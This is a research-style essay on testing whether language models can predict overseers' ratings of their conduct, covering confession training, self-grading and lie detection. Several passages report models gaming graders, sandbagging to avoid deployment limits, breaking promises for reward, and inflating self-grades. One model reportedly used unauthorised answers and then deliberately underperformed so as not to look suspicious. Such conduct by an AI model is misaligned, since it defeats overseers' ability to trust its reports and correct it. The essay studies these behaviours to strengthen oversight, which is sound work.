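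Paired choices also lose information about level. Every choice for one statement is a choice against another, so a simple tally has the same total whether a model has many faults or few. Okada and colleagues address this with a statistical model that gives each statement a hidden strength and treats each answer as depending on the difference between two strengths. A developer who only wants to know which faults a model expects the developer's staff to mind most needs only the ranking.

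When a questionnaire asks a model to choose between two descriptions, they shouldn't be too far apart. Weckauff and colleagues asked their models which description they resembled more, that of a plainly aligned AI or a plainly misaligned one. The copies trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although the worst of their ten replies was harmful on 65% to 97% of questions. On scales of self-assessed misalignment, the same copies rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, up from 0.04 before the bad training. The choice between extremes didn't show that partial admission. Each option in a pair should also come first half the time, because models can favour an option for its position.

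### The list experiment

Survey researchers use list experiments to ask about things people won't admit, such as racial prejudice or drug use. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements and report how many they agree with, without saying which. The other half see the same list with one sensitive statement added. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement:

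$$\tau = \bar{Y}_{\text{with}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{without}}$$

A developer could give a model lists of statements, add "It sometimes deletes files that users wanted to keep" to half of the lists, and ask of each list, "How many of these would the staff say about you?"

*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5, with 100 replies to each version of each list. The four ordinary statements were that two plus two equals five, that the Earth revolves around the Sun, that dolphins are mammals and that the Earth is flat. The four sensitive statements were that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination and a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. Adding the mass surveillance statement raised the count of endorsed statements in all three models, and adding any of the other three raised it in Sonnet and Gemini. Asked directly for a yes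 or no, Sonnet endorsed none of the sensitive statements. Adding the false statement that the Sun rises in the west did not change the counts, so a longer list did not raise them by itself.

Those lists, however, do very little to hide a respondent's answer. Two of the ordinary statements are plainly true and two plainly false, so an attentive model counts two, and an answer of three openly endorses the sensitive statement. Models that were hiding their views should have hidden them here too. They may find it easier to count a debatable claim as acceptable than to say "yes" to it. Hiding the answer requires ordinary statements that the model sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects, which makes the counts noisier. If counts vary by about half a point from reply to reply, 100 replies per version give an estimate accurate to within about 0.14.

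A deeper problem is that list experiments protect people by revealing only group results, and this protection disappears when one model supplies all the replies. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) lists the lack of individual results as a drawback, and adds that list experiments often fail, perhaps because the sensitive item changes how respondents answer the others. When all the replies come from one model, researchers can learn about that model, but a model that understood the method would know that its count reveals its answer to the sensitive item. Blandfort and Pawar tried a list experiment wherever direct questions about behaviour had failed, and found no effect despite having enough data to detect one.

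| Design | What it can show | What must hold | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ratings on the same statements | Accuracy, and insight beyond the self-rating | Model and staff read statements alike; self-ratings are reliable | Noise passes for insight; full agreement hides it |
| Predicting the mark for one session | Whether the model can tell which sessions staff will dislike | Marks vary; the model also gives its own mark | Guessing near the average looks accurate |
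| Statements chosen for disagreement | Predictions that can't be copies of the self-rating | Fresh ratings confirm the disagreement | Gaps chosen by chance shrink on retesting |
| Two overseers who disagree | Knowledge of particular overseers | Each overseer is consistent | Stereotypes about job titles |
| A changed standard | That predictions depend on beliefs about the overseer | The notice leaves the self-rating alone | The model adopts the new standard, or only reads the notice |
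| Paired comparisons | The order of faults despite denial | Options are equally flattering | Level is invisible; extreme options hide partial admissions |
| The list experiment | A view the model won't state | Other answers stay the same; the list gives real cover | Miscounting; the model may see through it |

### Fresh or shared conversations

All seven designs require the developer to decide what the model can see when it answers. Kocielnik and colleagues have the best evidence on this. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, compared models' answers to broad personality questionnaires with their behaviour in separate conversations. Only about 24% of the links between answers and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected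 by chance.

The 2026 study asked 11 models narrower questions about their intentions in a particular task, such as whether they meant to flip cards carefully in a gambling game. It tested each model under 54 combinations of settings and correlated the stated intention or attitude with the behaviour, first within the same conversation and then across two separate ones.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
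|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to the user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the tasks were in the same conversation, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, about as high as the same kind of question reaches with people. Broad personality questions didn't predict behaviour even in this arrangement. When the two were in separate conversations, the correlation for giving in to the user disappeared. The models' stated intentions stayed fairly stable across the two arrangements (0.59), but their behaviour didn't (−0.02), so seeing the questionnaire had been influencing what they did. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation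 overall. Kocielnik and colleagues advise developers to collect self-reports and behaviour in separate sessions.

The same advice applies to ratings, since a model that can see its self-rating may keep its prediction close to it.

With transcripts, a model's answers also depend on where the action appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the same actions either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up to the model's own earlier turn. Models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, this made them five times more likely to approve a code patch written under the influence of malicious instructions planted in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 as a follow-up. Just telling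 a model that it had written something had little effect, but Chae, Kim and colleagues found that such labels changed scores in their story task, so a developer should vary the label as well.

The bias was strongest for work the model had just produced and weak for work by others. A developer who tests a model on stock transcripts will therefore tend to overrate its judgement of its own work. The fairest way to measure whether the model knows the standard is to show it its own transcript in a user's message in a fresh conversation. If the model will have to assess itself halfway through real tasks, the developer should test it that way too.

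### Order, wording and scales

Models also show more social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, as a questionnaire goes on. In a 2024 study, Aadesh Salecha, Johannes Eichstaedt and others gave models a 100-question personality survey in batches of different sizes. They told Stanford HAI, a research institute on human-centred AI, that after several questions a model inferred it was taking a personality test, and its answers became more agreeable, more outgoing and less neurotic. Salecha compared the shift to an average person jumping to the 90th percentile for extroversion. When the researchers told the model what the survey was, its answers shifted from the start. Shuffling and paraphrasing the questions didn't reduce the shift, and reversing their wording reduced it only a little.

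The models in that study are old, but asking only one question per conversation, as Contreras did, is an easy precaution. If the questions have to share a conversation, half the runs should start with the self-rating and half with the predicted rating.

Reverse-worded items can still detect a model that agrees with everything. On a 7-point scale, answers to "Asks before deleting files" and "Deletes files without asking" should add up to about 8. If they add up to 11, the model is scoring each statement about 1.5 points too high. The staff should also rate both wordings, because people tend to agree with statements too.

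A scale works better when its points describe behaviour, such as "1 = never asks" and "7 = always asks". Without such labels, models may use a scale differently from people. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), people's satisfaction with their encounters averaged 3.29 out of 5 (SD 1.12), while GPT-3.5 put it at 4.02 (SD 0.40). But detailed anchors can reveal the standard being tested. Weckauff and colleagues gave their models the judge's full scoring guide, so their test couldn't show whether the models already knew the standard. To test for that knowledge, the labels should describe how often something happens and leave out how much the staff mind.

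### Naming the overseer and blinding them

The question "How would your overseer rate you?" doesn't specify the overseer, so the model may base its answer on its developer's published policy or on an average user. Naming the company is more precise, but may prompt the model to repeat phrases from training about the company's values. Describing the people and what they will read, such as "four staff who will see this transcript but not the logs", avoids both problems. The developer can use the company's name in a subset of the questions to test whether it changes the predictions.

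The staff shouldn't see the model's ratings before they mark its sessions, or know which model they are reading. Hiding the questionnaire isn't always enough, because transcripts can also contain the model's descriptions of its own work, like "I carefully checked the backup first". If the staff will see such remarks in their ordinary work, the test should include them. To learn how the staff judge the actions alone, the developer should remove the remarks from a sample of sessions and have other staff mark those.

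### Do questionnaires say anything about agents?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, object to the common practice of testing a model's safety by describing a hypothetical situation and asking what it would do. Companies increasingly deploy models as agents, inside software that gives them tools, memory and long tasks. Questionnaire answers are informative only if they match how the model behaves inside that software, across the situations it will meet there. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers probably don't carry over to agents.

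In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will retire its weights tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. An agent in the same position would see a workspace with lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about the new version. Nobody would point out the opportunity or offer two options. The agent could take many small steps, each harmless on its own, and its earlier steps would shape the later ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat and then carried them out as agents.

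A model's questionnaire answers might still match its behavior if it can predict what it would do as an agent and reports that prediction truthfully. The paper questions whether models meet either condition. A developer's training data contain almost nothing about the behavior of a model that doesn't exist yet. A one-paragraph scenario also fits many real situations, so a good answer would have to average over them, including the rare ones where the worst harm happens. The paper calls its evidence preliminary, but its conclusion agrees with Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that most models' stated intentions didn't carry over to a second conversation.

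In a footnote, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young exempt from their objection questionnaires that only test whether a model can predict human ethical judgements. Asking a model to predict a rating is close to such a test, since the developer checks the prediction directly against what the overseers say. The exemption covers every design in the table as long as the developer concludes only that the model can predict the overseers' judgements. The objection applies in full if the developer concludes from a high predicted rating that the agent will behave well.

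The designs that use finished transcripts are the safest because the model predicts the marks staff gave to real agent sessions, so nobody has to assume that a description matches the behaviour. These designs are the single-session prediction, the two disagreeing overseers and the changed standard. The other four ask about general habits, so the model has to summarise its conduct as an agent, which it may know only from chat. Blind predictions have the same weakness, but the developer then runs the task and can check them. No design can guarantee that later sessions will resemble the ones in the test.

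### The missing study

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to combine a language model's self-ratings, its predictions of human overseers' ratings, and those overseers' actual ratings of the same things. Contreras collected self-ratings and people's ratings but no predictions. Zhang, Shan and colleagues collected predictions and a judge's scores, but no separate self-ratings and no ratings from people.

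Weckauff and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model's predictions follow the judge beyond the model's own opinion. Their models rated themselves, predicted an evaluator's scores and received scores. But the self-ratings used pairs of words such as "good" and "evil", while the predictions concerned 350 particular replies, so the two can't go into one partial correlation. Each model also rated its own replies for harm, with the replies presented as another AI's work. Those ratings cover the same replies as the predictions, so a reanalysis could run the test. It would still be limited to one judge, GPT-4o mini, and to models that the researchers had deliberately damaged.

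### A protocol

The number of items depends on the smallest insight worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of $r$ at the usual 5% significance level, with one control variable, a developer needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 4$$

For $r = 0.2$ this gives 195 items, compared with about 780 for 0.1 and 86 for 0.3. Noise raises the number. If agreement is 0.5 and the staff's marks have a reliability of 0.7, a true $r$ of 0.2 will appear as 0.16, and the developer needs about 300 items. Overlap between items also raises the number. If five items concern each habit and, after removing the self-rating, both the predictions and the staff's marks correlate at 0.5 among those five, the requirement doubles to about 390.

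The following version concerns care with files and uses one session per task, which keeps the items nearly independent.

1. Decide who the overseers are, what they will see and whether the target is one person's mark or an average. Write down the expected results.
2. Collect 250 different file-handling tasks of the kind users bring. Use 50 to choose the wording and estimate reliability, and keep 200 for the test.
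3. Before each task, ask the model for three marks from 1 to 7: the one it would give its own session, the one the staff will give it, and the one the same staff would give a typical AI assistant. Ask each question in a fresh conversation.
4. Run the model on the task as an agent, with its usual tools, and log what it does.
5. Have the staff mark the sessions without seeing the predictions. Mix in sessions by two or three other models on the same tasks, with the names removed, to supply the average marks that assistants get.
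6. Show the model each of its transcripts in a user's message and ask again for its own mark and the staff's.
7. On 40 of the sessions, repeat step 6 with a strict notice and a lenient one, and have staff mark them under both rules.
8. Test the method on two copies of the model whose answers should be predictable. Tell one copy exactly how the staff mark, and tell the other to predict whatever mark it would give itself. The first should become more accurate and the second should show no insight. If the second does, noise in the self-ratings is producing it.
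9. Calculate the error in level and the partial correlation separately for the predictions made before and after the model saw its session. Repeat the calculation for a range of assumed reliabilities.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend a check like step 8 for safety tests in general, using models trained to have a known fault. With two wordings of each question and ten repeats, steps 3 and 6 require 20,000 short replies.

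Human raters are the main expense. Contreras's data imply that a reliable mark on guardedness takes 16 raters per session, so 200 sessions would need 3,200 marks. At the rate Contreras paid, those marks would cost about $1,300 for short replies. Rating long agent sessions would cost far more, as would rating the other models' sessions or using the developer's own staff.

Comparing steps 3 and 6 helps to locate a fault. A model that predicts badly beforehand and well afterwards knows the staff's standard but not its own behaviour. If it predicts badly both times, it probably doesn't know the standard, and it may or may not know its own behaviour. If its early predictions are good but match what it expects for a typical assistant, it has shown only generic knowledge. With 200 tasks, the margin of error on the partial correlation is about ±0.14, so a result near zero would rule out a true correlation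 of 0.2.

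## Knowing the verdict and stating it honestly

Suppose a model deletes a folder that the user wanted, predicts that the staff will give it a 5 for care with files, and gets a 2. It may not have known how the staff would see the deletion, it may judge its own work too kindly, or it may have expected the 2 and said 5 anyway.

Let $E$ be the mark the model really expects. The error in the predicted rating then has two parts:

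$$P - O = (P - E) + (E - O)$$

$E - O$ is the error in the model's expectation, and $P - E$ is the difference between its report and that expectation.

- Ignorance: the model lacks facts about its behaviour or the staff's standard, and says what it expects. Over many kinds of behaviour its errors go both ways, so $E - O$ averages about zero.
- Favourable bias: the model says what it expects, but it expects too much, so $E - O$ averages above zero.
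- Deliberate misreporting: the model expects one mark and states another, so $P - E$ isn't zero.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, define a lie as a statement the model making it believes to be false, so only misreporting is a lie. Some answers fit none of the three neatly, since a model that says 5 out of habit may have formed no expectation. The flattering first-person answers that Blandfort and Pawar recorded could be of this kind. The largest error was on misuse of tools under pressure, where models put their own rate 0.42 too low, but the size of an error doesn't show whether the models knew better.

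### What would tell them apart

A developer can change one thing at a time and see whether the prediction moves.

| Test | Ignorance | Favourable bias | Deliberate misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the model its transcript and some sessions the staff have marked | Error shrinks | Error shrinks, but stays on the high side | Little change |
| Ask about behaviour that nobody minds | Errors just as large | Small errors | Small errors |
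| Change what a low prediction costs the model | No change | No change | Prediction moves |
| Look for acts that make sense only if the model expects a low mark, such as deleting a log | None | None | Sometimes present |

Wang and colleagues used a version of the third test, collecting multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when the question was neutral but wrongly when the user seemed to want the answer for a harmful purpose. The correct answers show that the model knew the answers. To test predicted ratings this way, a developer could tell the model in one conversation that a low prediction will send the session to manual review, and in another that nobody will act on the prediction. The first notice may also make the staff sound stricter, so the developer should check whether it changes predictions for other models' sessions too.

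Asking the same question many times can also help. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* examines Qwen3 models, which their developer trained to censor politically sensitive subjects. The models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they know more than their usual answers show. This works less well for ratings. If a model gives a rating of 5 twenty-eight times and 2 twice, the 2s may be the truthful answers, or they may just be random variation.

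Programs that detect lies directly are less reliable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a false statement only counts as a lie if there is evidence that the model believes the opposite. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. They trained 13 models to reason openly about a hidden behaviour and then deny it. Detectors that read a model's internal activity or its output probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told models to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie, where 0.5 is chance. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had built these models to show their beliefs in their reasoning. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, also found that detectors trained on lies barely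 beat untrained ones in unfamiliar cases.

Admissions can also be false. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and concealment that nobody had trained into it, and it confessed on 17% to 27% of them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a model that gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession that matched no trait its makers had implanted, with details that came largely from the question. A model that predicts a low mark for itself may therefore be making that up too.

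### Rewarding a report only for honesty

If a model misreports because admitting a fault costs it reward, a developer can try removing the cost. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The training works as follows:

1. The model answers a request as usual, and the training rewards the answer for a mixture of qualities, including correctness, style, helpfulness and safety.
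2. A system message asks for a confession, which is a second output about that answer. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
3. A separate judge scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered. It needs no answer key showing whether the model really complied.
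4. The score rewards the confession and never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated and admits it keeps whatever the cheating earned and collects the reward for the admission too.

A confession is a close relative of a predicted rating, since it too depends on knowing both the standard and the behaviour.

Each answer and its confession have four possible outcomes:

| | Model doesn't confess | Model confesses |
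|---|---|---|
| Model complied | True negative | False positive |
| Model didn't comply | False negative | True positive |

OpenAI puts the probability of a false negative at 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It describes this as the chance that the model both fails to comply and doesn't confess, so the figure is a share of all answers. The share of failures that go unconfessed is higher and depends on how often the model fails. It would be about 9% if the model failed on half of its answers, and 44% if it failed on a tenth. The 4.4% also leaves out false positives.

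OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to confusion, which counts as ignorance under the definitions above: either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026), compares confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made the model much more likely to say outright that it had failed an instruction because of its misbehaviour, but made little difference to confessions when the model had behaved well.

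The exception was a test of sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, in which the model learns that its developer won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. In most of the failed confessions, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. But an overseer would judge a deliberate failure far more harshly than a mistake, so the omitted reason would change the verdict.

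### Candour or a guess at what the judge will accept

Confession training may teach a model to predict the confession judge instead of to be candid. The argument has three premises:

1. A judge scores the confession, and the judge can be wrong.
2. Training makes the model more likely to write confessions that the judge scores highly.
3. In some cases the judge scores a false confession above a true one, because it misses the misconduct or can't follow an honest account of it.

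In those cases training favours the false confession, so a model that follows its training will write what the judge accepts.

The first premise is true by design. The second describes what reinforcement learning does, although it can only strengthen confessions the model sometimes writes. The third must be true in some cases for any fallible judge. The step to the conclusion is the weak point because it requires the model to tell which cases those are. If it can't, always telling the truth may earn more reward than guessing where a lie would pass.

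Good results on ordinary tests can't show whether a model is candid or predicting the judge, since both kinds of model write the same confession wherever the judge is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two motives in ordinary tasks. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training, and gave two copies of each a set of artificial documents. One copy's documents said that the program grading its work rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

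The honesty of a late version of o3 depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. It broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Højmark and colleagues instilled these beliefs through training because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

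They didn't study confessions, but a developer could adapt their method. One copy of a model would learn that the confession judge prefers clean reports while the company wants admissions, and the other copy would learn the reverse. If the model is candid, the two copies' confessions should hardly differ.

### Whether honesty is the easiest way to score well

Barak and colleagues reply that honesty is the easiest way for a model to earn reward in a confession. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them, so the trick earns more on average. The confession is a separate task. A denial may also fool the judge half the time, but a model that tricked the tests can show how it did so, which is easy for the judge to check. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, admitting the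 trick earns more than denying it.

OpenAI has some evidence for this. It deliberately trained the model with a weak judge that was bad at counting, on tasks that set the number of words in each sentence. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge's accuracy on the answers fell. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but those became more truthful, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

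Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward of this kind favours honesty, although they trained models to give honest answers and not confessions. In one task a model reads a Python function and calls it correct or buggy. "Correct" always earns $b$, because nobody checks it. "Buggy" earns $r$, but only if the model supplies an input on which the function really fails. If the model manages this in a share $p$ of its attempts, honesty should survive when

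$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of their models found a working input 73.5% of the time, so by this rule $r$ has to be at least 1.36 times $b$. Across seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, most runs well below the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly every time, and no run above it did. The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters.

The results also show the risk of rewarding admissions too much. When $pr/b$ was 3, the two code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. A confession judge that over-rewards admissions could produce false confessions in the same way.

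In their example, Barak and colleagues assume that a denial works half the time. One critic considers subtle tampering that the judge has only a 0.1% chance of noticing, and assumes a 5% chance that the judge misunderstands an honest account and marks it down. A model that confesses a trivial fault and leaves out the tampering gets full marks 99.9% of the time, against 95% for one that admits the tampering. If the judge also penalized omissions it caught, the penalty would have to be about 49 times the reward for a good confession before honesty scored higher on average. A bonus for admitting serious faults would need to be only about 5% of that reward, but it would also reward models for inventing faults that the judge can't check.

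OpenAI's researchers answer that a model is rarely so sure of what the judge will miss, and that the judge can have more computing time than the model it checks. This reply is reasonable for today's egregious hacks, which are easy to prove once the model points them out. The reply gets weaker as models improve, because a more capable model should be better at predicting the judge and at misconduct that is hard to explain. If the model reports that nothing is wrong, checking that report is as hard as checking the original work.

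A judge that consistently overlooks one kind of fault always rewards the model when it leaves that fault out of its report, whereas training would average over random mistakes. Training against lie detectors carries a similar risk, and *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that it can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the conditions.

### How far self-report training has shown more honesty

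OpenAI's experiment is one of several in which researchers trained models to report on themselves. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, wrongly half the time, and then said truthfully whether the answer had been right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights although they cost far more, and told it to keep the aim confidential. Questioning never revealed the untrained model's aim, but with the trained model it scored 0.98 on a measure of detection where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The test showed that the model would report its instructions, whether or not it had followed them. Weaker obedience may explain some of the effect, since the model followed system instructions over conflicting user ones 72% of the time before training and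 61% after.

Li and colleagues tried two variations of the training. In one, they trained only the admissions, with the wrong answers already written into the conversation, and the model revealed no details of its aims on any task. In the other, they used hard questions that the model always got wrong. Admissions that matched the model's beliefs carried over to the secret aims much better than admissions that matched only the correct answers, which mostly failed to carry over. This is a problem for confession judges, which can't see what a model believes and may reward a report that is accurate but insincere.

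Wang and colleagues tested models that lie in five settings. For three of the settings, they had trained the models to lie or conceal something. Training the models to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, although this training was unrelated to the five settings. Adding prompts that encourage honesty raised the share to 65%.

Sam Marks, a researcher on that team, compared these two studies with OpenAI's. He concluded that training a model to correct its lies carries over to new situations, but only if the training covers cases where the model would otherwise have lied. The model in Li and colleagues' first variation already admitted such errors, so there was no dishonesty to train away. He also concluded that nobody had yet clearly succeeded in creating a separate output that stays honest when the model's other outputs don't.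 His team had tried this with a marked block of text, and it worked no better than making the whole model more honest.

Marks guesses that OpenAI's training made the confessions more thorough but not more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and OpenAI found no deliberate omissions in its confessions before or after. OpenAI's researchers accept that Marks may be right but don't rule out a gain in honesty. They point to the weak-judge experiment, where the model was cheating and still learned to admit it. They haven't run the same training without the confession reward, and Marks expects that confessions wouldn't have got worse there either. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a model can learn to cheat and admit it at the same time, but not that confession training caused the admissions.

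### When the model marks its own work

In confession training, a judge decides the reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when the model decides its own reward. Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of success instead of succeeding. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news stories, under three conditions. Grade inflation is the model's average grade for itself minus its average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

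| Condition | Model grades itself? | What sets the reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score | None to measure |
| "Honest" | Yes | Outside score | 0.55 |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade | 0.92 |

When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, its reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control condition. A model always gets at least as much reward from giving itself the top grade as from doing the task. The inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20, where there is a clear right answer. A model can also inflate its grades while still doing the task, as Mistral did on arithmetic, where its accuracy stayed at 0.75.

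The 0.55 in the "honest" condition looks like favourable bias, because nothing in that condition rewarded a high grade. It may overstate that bias, because the outside score for summaries counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low. The extra 0.37 in the self-grade condition comes from the reward, but it may not be misreporting. Training may simply have made high grades more likely, and the study didn't test whether the models knew that their work was worse than they said.

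Developers should therefore never use a model's self-rating or predicted rating as its reward, but they could reward a predicted rating for matching the staff's actual mark. Learning to predict the judge is the purpose of a predicted rating, though it is the failure to worry about in a confession. Even with this reward, a model would have a reason to predict high marks if low predictions led to closer inspection. Africa and Ting similarly warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence decisions about its deployment, even if the grades never affect its reward.

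### The same knowledge can warn or conceal

In the laptop case, the model falsely claimed to have checked a backup. If it correctly predicts the staff's marks both with and without the logs, it knows which fact would change their minds. It could then tell them that it never opened the backup, or keep them from looking at the logs. Its insight score is the same either way, because the score only compares its predictions with the marks.

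Models have used knowledge of how they would be judged both to deceive overseers and to confess. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI's word-counting model did both in one conversation. It wrote a false "(12)" to get past the judge, then confessed that the sentence didn't have 12 words.

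A model that states a false verdict may still know the true one. Before the main training began, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the logic puzzles. In ten models that later collapsed into bluffing, the probe could still tell a true case from a false one 92% to 99% of the time when given one of each. But when it judged cases one at a time by the original cutoff, it classified most of the false ones as true, so a developer relying on that cutoff would have missed the bluffing.

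A developer who wants evidence of alignment has to measure what the model does with its knowledge. For each session, the developer can collect the same two predictions in a separate conversation, then check whether the model's ordinary report to the user mentioned the damaging fact. Where the model expects the two marks to differ most, disclosure should be most reliable if the model is candid and least reliable if it is concealing. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a way to code the reasoning behind such reports. Two LLM judges recorded separately whether a model recognised a conflict, whether it considered that a grader or auditor might notice, and whether it decided to leave the conflict out of its report.

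A low insight score isn't reassuring either. A model concealing its misalignment might also misreport its predictions on the questionnaire, which would make its insight look worse than it is. A model that doesn't know it is misaligned would have nothing to conceal yet, so its frankness would be weak evidence of how it would behave later.
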